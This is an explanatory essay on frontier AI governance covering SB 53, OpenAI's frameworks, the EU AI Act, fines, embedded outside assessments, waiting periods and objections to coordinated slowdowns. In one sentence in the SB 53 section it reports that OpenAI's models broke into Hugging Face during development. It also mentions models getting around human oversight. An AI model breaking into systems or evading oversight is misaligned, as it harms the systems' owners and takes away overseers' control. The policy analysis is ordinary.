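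A three-week delay like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro could now be illegal in California. But the law exempts access that a company gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might still try to call a public release an experiment.

SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework and then follow the weaker rules. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore deals with companies that secretly skip a test they have promised, but it does not prevent them from openly dropping the promise.

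Companies can also keep their most ambitious promises out of binding documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a separate policy to meet its legal obligations, while describing the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new policy has no competitor clause. If residual risks exceed acceptable levels, OpenAI must add safeguards before deployment, whatever its rivals have done.

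This makes the legal document stricter than the voluntary one in one respect. But OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable, and the legal document mostly covers released models. It covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework goes further by requiring safeguards while a Critical model is still in development, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

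The European Union's AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum standard. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks from chemical weapons or loss of control over a model. A company that weakened its safety policy too far could therefore break the Act even if it announced the change. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which most leading American developers have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

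In the worked example with D = 200, a fine had to exceed 17.2% of the market's value to remove the gain from being the only firm to cut corners. In a $10 billion market, that would be $1.72 billion. California's $1 million fine for a single violation would make no difference to the decision, apart from the bad publicity. A European fine of 3% of revenue would be $1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion in revenue, which is just enough if the company were sure to be caught.

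### Proposals to slow down together

The AI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 wanted the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. A neutral body would have to verify that every company was slowing down.

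In November 2026, Amodei proposed laws that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The laws would also let the government block a dangerous training run. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposed a general pause.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supported combining collective action by developers with government measures to change developers' incentives and help monitor them. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. In September 2026, Altman backed independent auditors, though he said pacing did not mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

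Some outside checking has begun without a law requiring it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. They should see much more than a tester with a few days' access to a model. But OpenAI invited them and could decide not to repeat the arrangement.

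Checking whether a company follows its policy is also hard. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) compares several methods. A reviewer could grade the promises as written, but people may disagree about what a vague promise requires. Or the company could first turn each promise into specific controls, as companies do for financial audits. For example, "We will protect our model weights" might become "two named officials must approve any copy of the weights". Staff would find such a rule easier to follow, and reviewers could check it.

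The remedies differ in whether they deal with fear or with temptation.

| Remedy | Against fear | Against temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor clause | Lets a company respond once a rival has cut, so it has less reason to cut first | Does little |
| Published evidence of careful testing | Reassures a company whose rivals really are careful | Does little unless customers or investors punish carelessness |
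| Fines for breaking a published policy | Make rivals' promises more believable | Work if they exceed the gain and the company cannot weaken the policy first |
| Compulsory outside testing | Assures each company that its rivals face the same tests | Works if a bad result can stop a release |
| A waiting period for everyone | Removes the lead that a careless rival could gain | Removes the lead that a company could gain by being careless |

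Unlike most measures, a waiting period shared by all firms addresses both motives at once. Suppose that in the worked example neither firm can reach customers sooner by testing briefly, so each has a 50% chance of winning whatever it does. With D = 200, a firm now gets 46 by testing fully and 38 by testing briefly if its rival is careful, or 38 and 30 if its rival is careless. Full testing is better in both cases, even without a fine for brief testing. Amodei's wait would apply to using a model for research but not to selling it, so it would remove only part of the head start.

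### Objections to common rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. This can happen even if the people who propose the rules are sincere. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one with $100 million. SB 53 reduces this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A waiting period is also less open to this objection than an expensive audit, because it delays the leaders too.

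A coordinated slowdown could also give a few companies too much power if they agreed among themselves who could build what. OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. This risk is a reason to have public officials write and enforce the rules, though officials must also be bound by rules. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI with little transparency, and that Anthropic had to suspend two models entirely for several weeks.

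China presents a more difficult problem. If every American developer has to wait 75 days and Chinese developers do not, an American lead of 90 days could shrink to 15. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American companies and officials fear this would let China take the lead, and that freely downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap. Some experts therefore propose an agreement like those on nuclear weapons, with each side able to verify what the other is doing. Until there is one, a national rule can reduce the fear of domestic rivals but may increase the fear of foreign ones. This is a reason to keep a national waiting period shorter than the American lead rather than to have no rules.

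The last objection is that companies use the race as an excuse. They can ask the government to slow everyone down, win praise for asking, and carry on as before while they wait for an answer. The statement "Pacing the Frontier" contained no demands on OpenAI itself, and it was not purely a protest by worried employees, because Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios.

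In 2026, three companies slowed down without waiting for a treaty or a law, which undermines the strongest version of the excuse, that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Google withheld Argon in September, and Anthropic postponed its next training run in November. These delays were short or partial. A company could still reasonably argue that it would lose its place at the frontier if it paused alone for a year, but fear of rivals is not a good reason to refuse a few more weeks of testing.
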